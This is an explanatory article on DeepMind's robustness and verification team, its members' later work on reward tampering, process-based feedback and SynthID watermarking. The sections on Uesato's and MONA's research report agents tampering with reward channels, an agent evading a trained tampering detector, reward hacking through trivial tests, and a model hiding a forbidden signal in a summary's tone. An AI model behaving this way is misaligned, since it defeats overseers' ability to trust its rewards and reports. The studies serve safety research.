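# From DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team to watermarking and alignment research

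## The Robust and Verified AI team, its methods and its members

The Robust and Verified AI team was a research group at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its researchers searched for inputs that make neural networks fail, trained networks to withstand such inputs, and tried to prove mathematically that a network cannot fail within stated limits. Pushmeet Kohli, who came to DeepMind from Microsoft Research in 2017, led the team.

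Several people who did this work later moved to other subjects. Jonathan Uesato moved to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Sven Gowal and Sumanth Dathathri went on to work on SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated content. DeepMind does not seem to have announced the team's end, so any account of it must be inferred from papers, biographies and job histories.

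The team set out its purpose in March 2019 in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), using terms from software engineering. A specification is a property that a system's outputs must satisfy for a stated set of inputs, and a bug is any behaviour that violates a specification. A specification might require that an image classifier ignore tiny changes to a picture, that a robot never take a catastrophic action, or that predictions obey the laws of physics. Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on examples held back from training, which measures its average performance, but the team was concerned with its worst-case performance.

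Kohli gave a fuller account that June to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, an episode of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He argued that training examples only partly describe what people want from a machine, so somebody has to check whether it has learned the rest. He called his group and DeepMind's technical AGI safety team "sister teams" because they shared techniques, though his dealt with the failures of present systems and the other with those of much more powerful ones. He also rejected the idea that safety work slows progress, and compared it to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. His first concern at DeepMind had been making machine learning safe to deploy, and by the time of the interview he also ran the laboratory's science programme, which included its work on protein structure.

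### Testing, training and proof

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Kohli and colleagues showed a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labelled correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, about two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image, the classifier labelled it a race car with the same confidence.

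Adversarial testing searches for such inputs, and its results depend on the strength of the attack. Many models that seemed robust under weak attacks scored close to 0% under stronger ones, and even a strong attack can miss an input that fools the model. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error and pulls them back when they leave the allowed range. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200 steps of this attack from ten random starting points on a handwritten eight, and the network still classified it as an eight. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same limits that made the network classify it as a two.

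The team applied the same idea to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. One method searched directly for situations in which an agent would earn the least reward. Another trained a second model to predict, from experience, where the agent was likely to fail, and concentrated the tests there. Failures that would have taken days to find by random testing turned up in minutes. Agents that on average matched human performance in a 3D navigation task failed completely on some very simple mazes, and still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls.

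Robust training builds the search for bad inputs into learning. Instead of minimising the average error on the training data, it minimises the average of the worst errors that a small change can cause:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input and ε for the most that any one pixel may change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is hard to compute because nobody can try every δ. Adversarial training estimates it using the worst change that an attack can find. This estimate is only a lower bound, since the true worst case may be worse, as with the handwritten eight.

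Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a set. Gowal and colleagues wrote specifications as linear inequalities on the network's outputs. For a classifier, each wrong label's score minus the right label's score must be at most zero for every permitted change to the image. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel's value with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer to get an upper bound on that difference. Kohli compared this to a room, which holds infinitely many points but is enclosed by six planes.

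A small example shows the mechanism. Let y = 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoints are 0.5 and 0.2, so the midpoint of y is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each input can stray by 0.1 from its midpoint. The signs of the multipliers don't affect how far y can stray, so its maximum distance from 0.8 is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. So y must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, which proves the specification "y is above 0.4" for all the infinitely many values of a and b in these ranges. A layer of a real network consists of many such formulas. The usual step between layers, which sets negative values to zero, is easier because one only has to apply it to the two ends of each range.

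Intervals don't capture how quantities are connected. Suppose that y is a network's score for a wrong label, w = 2a is its score for the right one, and the specification is that y − w never exceeds zero. Taken separately, y can be as high as 1.1 and w as low as 0.8, which allows a difference of 0.3, so the proof fails. Yet the specification is true, because both scores depend on the same a and y − w is −b, which is always negative. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem by merging the network's last layer with the specification before computing the bound, but the bounds are still loose in earlier layers. Methods of this sort are sound but incomplete, meaning that a successful proof guarantees the specification holds, but it may also hold when the proof fails.

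Gowal and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds, which earlier researchers had concluded were too crude to be of much use and had passed over for tighter, slower methods. At each step they minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss, in which the right label had its lowest possible score and every wrong label its highest. They began with only the ordinary loss and no permitted change to the image, then gradually increased both the permitted change and the weight on the worst-case loss. Computing the bounds took about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, and the networks adapted during training until the bounds were tight.

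The table gives the verified error rate, the share of test images for which the researchers could not prove that the answer stays right.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Best earlier result | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | none | 93.87% |

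These were the best results of their time, but proof was still far from practical use. On the shrunken ImageNet photographs, the guarantee covered about 6% of the images, against changes half the size of the one that had made a classifier label the sloth a race car. The true error rates may be somewhat lower, at least on the smaller datasets, because the researchers counted an image as vulnerable whenever their solver ran out of time.

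The team had another way to prove that a network meets a specification. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues treated verification as a search for the largest violation of the specification, and used duality, a standard optimisation tool, to set an upper bound on that violation. This gave tighter bounds and worked for more kinds of network.

### Who belonged to the team

The March 2019 post lists the members of the "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group" as Kohli, Dvijotham, Uesato, Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. It separately thanks more than a dozen collaborators from elsewhere in DeepMind. Two of them, Rudy Bunel and Timothy Mann, co-wrote the interval bound paper, so writing a paper with the group does not prove membership in it.

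Dathathri is not on the list and could not easily have been. Murray Wiki's *Sumanth Dathathri*, an alumni entry from a Caltech research group, dates the doctorate to 2 March 2020 and lists the next job as research scientist at DeepMind in London. The doctoral papers were about formal methods for control systems, which closely matched the team's interests, and joint work followed quickly. Dathathri's own website lists a preprint on training networks to satisfy specifications that unfold over time, written with Kohli, Dvijotham, Uesato, Gowal and Huang. It also lists a 2020 conference paper on verifying networks that were not trained with verification in mind. The site gives the job title as "Research Scientist, DeepMind" and names no team. The record supports calling Dathathri a close collaborator, but there is no direct evidence of formal membership at any point.

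### From small perturbations to harmful text

Kohli and colleagues ended their post with a list of open problems, including that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. For example, a limit on pixel changes can be written in one line of algebra, but there is no formula for what counts as an insult. Several of the same researchers encountered this problem with language models in a 2021 paper, on which Welbl, Amelia Glaese, Uesato, Dathathri, John Mellor and Huang were equal contributors and Kohli was a co-author.

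Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three ways of making the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They removed training documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic, keeping 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents depending on the threshold. They also drew up to four samples for each prompt and returned the first that a second classifier accepted. Finally, they used PPLM, a method Dathathri had developed with others before joining DeepMind, to steer the model's internal activity away from toxic text as it generates text.

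To measure the effect, the researchers took 100,000 prompts from the web and had the model write 25 continuations of each. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw that estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic, and recorded how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5. With toxic prompts, this happened 87% of the time for the untreated model and 8% of the time with all three methods combined. With harmless prompts, the rate fell from 44% to 1%.

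They then had at least three annotators rate each sample, and on average the annotators' ratings fell along with the classifier's. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were harmless according to the annotators. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", which the classifier had learnt to associate with abuse.

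The same bias appeared in the filtered models. Welbl and colleagues measured it through loss, which is higher when a language model predicts text less well. Before filtering, the loss was nearly identical on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered model already predicted the former less well (5.53 against 4.77). When the researchers used such tweets as prompts, the automatic score rated the filtered model's output as more toxic after African-American English. Human raters found no clear difference, though with only 100 samples per setting they could have missed a small one.

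The paper includes a worst-case bound, much like those of the verification work, which shows that loss can fail to reveal bias. If a filter on a model's output accepts at least a fraction ε of samples, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −(1/n) ln ε. For a filter that accepts one sample in ten and a text of 50 tokens, the maximum increase is about 0.05, even if the classifier behind the filter rejects every text that mentions an actress. A large gap in loss is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap does not rule it out.

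In June 2022 Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, went back a step and asked what such tests measure in the first place. Uesato, Huang, Welbl and Dathathri were again among the authors. They proposed six things that the designer of a test should settle:

- what real-world harm the test stands for
- whether the harm lies in how people are portrayed, in how resources are shared out, or in how well the model works for different groups
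- whether a single output does the harm or only a pattern across many
- the context, both in the text and around it
- who suffers: the person described, the reader, the supposed author or society at large
- which demographic groups the test compares

"He was a doctor" harms nobody, for example, but a model that nearly always makes its doctors male may do harm across many outputs. "They should all be killed" reads differently after a sentence about software experiments with a bug. Rauh and colleagues applied the scheme to 17 existing tests and found large gaps. None of the tests directly measured unfair sharing of resources, only four looked at single harmful outputs, and most used short texts. Rauh and colleagues also questioned the use of Perspective to score language models, because its design may assume different victims from those assumed when it is used in these tests.

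This work still concerns specifications, but it doesn't include proofs. A verifier needs a precise property to check, and here the property itself was in dispute. The language model's size also made proof harder. It was about 80 times as large as the largest of the three main networks in the interval bound paper, which had 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10.

The shift from verification to harmful text was gradual. ML Anthology's bibliographies of conference papers by Jonathan Uesato and Sumanth Dathathri both include *Make Sure You're Unsure*, a paper on verifying probabilistic specifications presented at NeurIPS in December 2021. Dvijotham, Stanforth and Gowal were also co-authors. Uesato and Dathathri therefore published on both verification and toxic text within a few months. For 2022, the bibliographies list only the paper on harmful text.

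### The last papers and the last uses of the name

*Make Sure You're Unsure* is also the last verification paper listed in ML Anthology's *Gowal, Sven*. Gowal continued to work on robustness without a break, with papers in 2022 and 2023 on adversarial attacks, corrupted images and automatic discovery of bugs in vision models. Dvijotham kept working on proof. ML Anthology's *Dvijotham, Krishnamurthy* lists *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* at NeurIPS 2023, but none of the other six people on the 2019 list co-authored it. The bibliography *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham* adds *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, from 2024. The old group's run of joint verification papers stopped after 2021, while work on testing and robust training continued.

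The name is harder to date. Its latest firmly dated use is in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a 2021 talk that credits joint work with members of the "Robust and Verified AI team at DeepMind". A former intern's online biography, from 2024 or later, also uses the name but gives no date for the internship, so it does not show that the team still existed when the biography was written.

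The team's name was never stable, so Kohli's biographies are poor evidence of what happened to it; the group could have lost a name while keeping its people and its work. The speaker's notes for Kohli (2019), *Towards robust and explainable artificial intelligence*, at the London School of Economics in May 2019, used both "Secure Machine Learning" and "Robust Machine Learning", two months after the post about the "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group". In the podcast interview, Kohli spoke of the "safe and robust AI team" and the "machine learning safety team". Literal's undated profile, *Pushmeet Kohli*, has him heading "Robust and Reliable AI" alongside AI for Science, and Applied Machine Learning Days' *Pushmeet Kohli* gives a similar joint title. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pushmeet Kohli* uses the past tense for the team, saying that he "established DeepMind's Safe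 and Reliable AI team" and now heads science and strategic initiatives.

### Dvijotham and Qin

MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, a mentor's biography from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Dvijotham as a co-founder of the team. Stackforce's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham*, a second-hand profile on a recruitment site, lists Dvijotham at DeepMind from August 2017 to October 2021 and then at Google. If those dates are right, Dvijotham left DeepMind in the same autumn that the group's last joint verification paper was on its way to publication. The profile lists Dvijotham at Google DeepMind again from April 2023, but Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group that month, so the employer's name may have changed while the job stayed the same.

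In June 2024 Dvijotham moved to ServiceNow, a business software company, and founded its AI security research team. DoomArena dates from this period, and ServiceNow AI Research's *AI Security* describes it as a framework for testing AI agents against evolving security threats. Dvijotham returned to Google DeepMind in August 2025 and now leads work there on secure and trustworthy agents.

The projects that Dvijotham offers to supervise through MATS would have fitted the 2019 programme well. One is realistic security testing for agents. Another would scale up provable defences, either by averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input or by building networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate. A third, under the heading "the science of specification", would take the formal languages that engineers use to describe unsafe robot behaviour, adapt them to AI agents,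 and find out what they cannot express.

Qin's later career is much less well documented. Gowal's bibliography lists Qin as a co-author on verification and robustness papers from 2019 and 2020, but on none after that. The next paper found is from July 2025, by Qin and Springenberg. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* shows that the common practice of training a language model on a filtered set of good answers maximises a lower bound on the reward that reinforcement learning would maximise directly. Weighting the examples differently makes the bound tighter, and a model trained this way scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. An online summary of the paper lists Qin and Springenberg under "Independent Research", which suggests that Qin had left DeepMind by then, but doesn't show when or why.

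## Jonathan Uesato's work on process- and outcome-based feedback

Uesato started publishing on alignment in 2020, while still writing verification papers with the team. Two papers from that November are about tampering, in which an AI agent interferes with the process that gives it feedback on its performance. Uesato and Ramana Kumar contributed equally to both. The other authors were Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Richard Ngo and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Of these authors, only Uesato is on the team's 2019 list.

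*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant could earn better ratings by being more useful, but also by getting the user dependent on addictive games, because a person with predictable wants is easier to please. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward signal. To remove this assumption, Kumar and colleagues built a simulated 3D world that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object.

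### Decoupled approval

The companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), proposed a remedy: making the feedback on an action independent of that action's effect on the feedback channel. At every step, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same policy (the rule that gives each action its probability). It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's approval. The supervisor is meant to consider long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise its immediate score.

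Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper by moving the blocks, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to the reading. An ordinary agent observes 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent tampers half the time but asks about an independently chosen action. The extra 10 then appears half the time whichever action it asks about. The average reading is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which preserves the supervisor's 1-point preference for working.

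The general proof has the same structure. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's approval of action k in situation s, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k | s) the probability that the agent chooses k. The average update to the policy is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Here ∇ log π is the direction that makes k more likely. The term with c splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, not on the action asked about. The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering.

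The proof assumes that tampering shifts every answer by the same amount, so it does not cover an agent that can change the answers to only some questions. The supervisor must also understand the environment well enough to judge where an action will lead.

In the main experiment, agents collected apples in a room and could unlock a door to reach a more valuable apple. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6% and earned 13.7, close to an agent whose tampering could not affect its reward (6% and 14.8). The same algorithm with approval but without decoupling tampered in 18%, so approval and the short horizon already accounted for much of the reduction in tampering.

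Uesato and colleagues also trained a network to detect tampering and penalised an ordinary agent whenever the detector fired. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. But the agent trained against it in effect found adversarial examples by learning to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. The experiments were small, with two training runs for most agents, and the approval came from a network trained on the true reward instead of from people.

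### The 2022 study

Two years later, Uesato and Kumar studied a related question in language models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training signals based only on the final answer with signals on each step of the reasoning. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions, with 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. All the systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

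One of the problems shows why the difference matters. It asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then stated that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. The researchers deliberately picked a bad example, but it would have passed a check of the final answer.

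Uesato and his colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. A teaching program can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but it would still show pupils solutions that have the right answer and a wrong step.

The most process-based method trained the model to imitate the human solutions in GSM8K. The most outcome-based method started with only five worked examples in the model's prompt and then used only final answers. It needed one to four tokens (word fragments) of human-written material per problem, while imitation needed hundreds.

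The researchers also trained two reward models to score solutions after every step. The outcome-supervised reward model learned from labels that depend on the final answer, so every step in the Tyrion solution would count as correct. For the process-supervised reward model, people marked the first major mistake in a solution. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so only the first step of the Tyrion solution would count as correct. After removing unreliable annotations and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

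At test time, each system generated 96 solutions to a problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common answer and picked one of its solutions at random. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, took the answer with the highest total and picked its best-scoring solution. For example, if three solutions scoring 0.2 each give the answer 12 and one scoring 0.9 gives 18, the first method selects 12 because it is more common, while the second selects 18 because 0.9 is higher than the total of 0.6 for 12.

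Some systems then improved by expert iteration, which alternates between selecting good samples and training on them. The model writes many solutions, a filter keeps the better ones, and the model learns to imitate those before writing the next batch. The researchers tried three filters:

- final-answer training keeps solutions that reach the right answer
- training with the outcome-supervised reward model keeps the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions
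- training with the process-supervised reward model generates 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the best one and continues from there

### Results

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Five examples, then final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
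| Imitation | Outcome-supervised reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Process-supervised reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Five examples, then outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then process-supervised reward model | Process-supervised reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

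Without a reward model, the outcome-trained system got almost as many answers right as the imitation-trained system but made many more mistakes in its reasoning. The best earlier results, from different systems, were 14.0% trace error and 16.8% final-answer error.

The system that reached 12.7% and 3.4% used both kinds of feedback. It started from human solutions, then learned from samples that an outcome-supervised reward model selected. The two reward models are also hard to compare because the researchers had few step labels and started the process-supervised model from a copy of the outcome-supervised one.

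The outcome-supervised reward model's predictions unexpectedly matched human step labels more often (85%) than outcome labels (77%), the kind it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer and comparing. Outcome labels also mark a sound first step as incorrect if the solution goes wrong later, which no model can foresee, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they considered only the last step. Selection by this reward model also cut trace error among the imitator's solutions with correct answers from 11.4% to 4.4%, which supports their explanation because checking answers alone could hardly have done this.

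The reward models also helped to identify problems that a system should skip. When the imitator with the process-supervised reward model skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

The trace error rates are noisy, since annotators checked 200 solutions per system and often disagreed. The outcome-trained system's rate of 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator is enough. The imitator's range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. The researchers also chose the best of five rounds of expert iteration by its error on the test problems, which may make those systems' final-answer results look slightly better than they are.

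Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics is probably a favourable case for outcome-based feedback, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In an example from *PAPO* (2026), an outcome-trained model got the answer wrong because it rejected a valid solution, claiming that 1 was "not a positive integer in the context of the circle's radius". In other tasks, bad behaviour may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its user into giving higher ratings.

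An argument about manipulation links this work to the 2020 papers. Uesato and colleagues argued that an assistant gains nothing from changing what its user will want later if people judge each action by itself. Penalising manipulation after the fact works only when somebody notices it. They described decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback. They didn't test the argument, since a model solving word problems has no user to manipulate. They advised using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere.

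### Later evidence on process-based feedback

OpenAI soon reported a result more favourable to process-based feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as the DeepMind study, and trained reward models based on GPT-4. Their process-supervised model selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time on 500 problems from MATH, a harder dataset than the one DeepMind used. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model.

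These two models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which a large reward model labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers concluded that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, which would explain the similar results in 2022, and that the advantage of step labels grows with their number. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model learns when it is trained against one.

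The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models at scale and rejected step scoring. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first model that earned reward for correct final answers and for using the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, whether outcome- or process-based, because such models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. The company had tried process reward models but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was right, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a model can learn to exploit a step scorer's systematic flaws.

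This is consistent with the 2022 advice, since a program can check the answers to competition problems. But DeepSeek's accuracy figures don't show whether the reasoning was sound. The first model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and reasoning in chess, where an engine can check a model's claims about a position. They first taught models to write their analysis in a fixed format. Outcome-only training then raised one model's rate of finding the best move from 21% to 53%. But the average error in its stated winning chances grew from 0.310 to 0.452, and it chose the move it had rated highest in only 72% of positions, down from 96%. When the researchers also rewarded correct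 intermediate claims, the model found the best move 54% of the time, its average error fell to 0.218, and it chose its highest-rated move in 98% of positions.

They found the same pattern on GSM8K, which makes the difference in trace error found in 2022 more credible, since those figures were noisy. Their method also avoids DeepSeek's objection because it checks claims with fixed rules instead of a learned scorer that a model could exploit. The method requires claims that a program can check, so it would not help with the manipulative assistant.

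*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses an effect like the one in the 2022 reward model. The method rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a solution's outcome is right, and this also makes the model better at checking individual steps.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested the argument about tampering most directly. It showed that scoring each step is not enough if training still adds up the rewards over all steps. In one task, a model was rewarded first for writing valid, correct tests for a program, and then for writing code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed. The paper's method, also called MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, so the reward for passing code does not reinforce writing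 easy tests. The resulting programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another task, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

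The hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. They described this method as conceptually related to decoupled approval. It separates the trained model from its own future actions, but the score still depends on consequences. The safety argument therefore requires that each step be trained only on its own reward, and that this reward reflect whether the step looks good to the overseer in advance. Feedback can be called "process-based" without meeting both conditions. The step-by-step training of 2022 met them, because it treated each step as a separate episode and people had judged the steps.

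MONA cannot stop a hack that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test results. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for 2025 systems, and they tested language models only on two-step tasks.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

The 2022 study lists nine authors, all affiliated with DeepMind, so Uesato was still there that November, about a year after the team's last joint verification paper. None of the other eight is on the team's 2019 list. The closest link to the team is Geoffrey Irving, who also co-authored the harmful-text paper. So Uesato had found new collaborators by 2020, while the verification papers continued, and stayed at DeepMind for at least two more years. This looks more like a gradual change of subject than a move forced by the team ending.

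OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists Uesato among the core contributors to preparedness, safety and policy, so the move from DeepMind to OpenAI happened between November 2022 and 2024. Lightman and colleagues thanked Uesato for feedback in May 2023, but they also thanked people outside OpenAI, so this does not narrow the date. Francis Song, another author of the 2022 study, also moved to OpenAI and is listed in its credits as a foundational contributor to the reasoning model o1. Uesato co-wrote o1's system card, according to the reference list of *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

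Uesato may have moved again, to Anthropic. *Breaking Bad* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, cites a work he wrote with Yanda Chen, Joe Benton, Carson Denison and others, several of them Anthropic researchers. The citation gives no affiliations, so the move can't be confirmed or dated from it.

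## Sven Gowal, image watermarking and the group behind SynthID

Unlike Uesato, Gowal stayed at DeepMind and kept working with images. He came to lead SynthID-Image, which marks a picture with changes too small for people to see. A matching detector can find these changes, which show that one of Google's AI models made or edited the picture. Google announced SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a trial for some cloud customers using its image generator, Imagen, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026).

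It is hard to tell when the work began. Patent Leaderboard's *Sven Adrian Gowal* lists a patent on verifying the origin of a digital object "using watermarking and embeddings", which the US patent office granted in September 2024. Ian Goodfellow, known for early research on adversarial examples, is a co-inventor. PatSnap's *Ian Goodfellow Patents & Innovation Profile* dates the patent to 2023 but gives no month, so it doesn't show how long before the announcement the work began.

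In 2020 Jamie Hayes, Dvijotham, Kohli and three others wrote *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media*. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) list it in *SynthID-Image* among the designs they followed. So two of the team's seven listed members were already working on the problem three years before SynthID launched, while the team was still publishing on verification.

Gowal's own publications on watermarking came later than the work itself. ML Anthology lists a NeurIPS 2023 paper on deliberately obfuscated images, written with Florian Stimberg and others, and a 2024 paper on model bias. Stimberg became a core contributor to SynthID-Image. The first watermarking paper on the list is from 2025, well over a year after SynthID became public.

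Gowal and colleagues thank Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, "for starting, sponsoring and advising throughout this project", so the idea may not have come from the researchers alone. The acknowledgement suggests that DeepMind's leadership wanted a watermark and that Gowal's experience suited the job.

### Marking a finished picture

A watermark establishes provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from. Gowal and colleagues distinguish this from guessing whether a picture looks artificial. Classifiers that do this are less reliable, and even a correct guess usually doesn't show which system made the picture. The industry standard C2PA also records provenance, by attaching a signed description to the file. A screenshot or an upload can remove that description, whereas a watermark is in the pixels themselves.

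SynthID-Image uses two neural networks. The encoder adds a watermark to a finished picture while leaving it looking almost identical, and the decoder scores a picture for the presence of the watermark. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Launches Watermarking Tool For AI-Generated Images* describes the detector's three possible results at launch: watermark found, watermark suspected, or no watermark found.

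Other systems add the watermark while generating the picture. Some of these methods cause no loss of quality in theory, but they may make a generator's pictures less varied, which is hard to test for. Adding the watermark this way also ties it to one generator. Google has many generators and keeps replacing them, so it would need a detector for each or one trained to recognise all their watermarks. Marking the finished picture lets Google use the same encoder for every current and future generator, and update the watermark or switch it off without changing the generator.

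The drawbacks are that the encoder always changes the picture and that marking takes extra time after generation. Gowal and colleagues aimed to keep that extra time below a tenth of the generation time. They expected decoding to become the larger burden, because websites and search engines may eventually check most pictures that people share.

### The training objective

The first requirement is that the decoder can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Let x be a picture, f the encoder and g the decoder. The decoder should answer +1 for the marked picture f(x) and −1 for the original. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average loss:

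min over f, g of E [ L(g(f(x)), +1) + L(g(x), −1) ]

On its own, this would let the encoder stamp a large black cross on every picture. The second requirement therefore limits the visible change, where d measures how different two pictures look to a person and ε is the largest difference allowed:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The third requirement is that the mark survives ordinary use. People crop pictures, compress them, add captions and apply filters. Let τ be an edit drawn at random from a collection of such changes. The objective becomes

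min over f, g of E [ L(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + L(g(τ(x)), −1) ], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε as before

The average now covers both pictures and edits. Training also includes edited originals, so that the decoder doesn't learn to mistake traces of an edit for a watermark.

The encoder can also hide a message, called the payload, which might identify the model or customer that produced the picture. For a message c of C bits, the encoder receives both x and c, and the decoder has to recover every bit:

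min over f, g of E [ L(g(τ(f(x, c))), c) ], again with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

SynthID-Image treats detection and message recovery as separate problems. The decoder can therefore recognise a mark even when editing has damaged the message.

These aims conflict. A stronger mark survives more editing and can carry more bits, but people are more likely to see it. At a fixed level of visibility, a longer message leaves less room for the redundancy that protects it. A logo in flat colours or a nearly uniform background is even harder to mark because it has no detail to hide the watermark in. Leaving such pictures unmarked avoids weakening the watermark on all the others.

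The mathematics is close to that of the team's earlier work on robust training, in which a small change to a picture must not affect the network's output. In watermarking, the decoder has to detect such a change, so the watermark is in effect an adversarial example that the network is meant to respond to.

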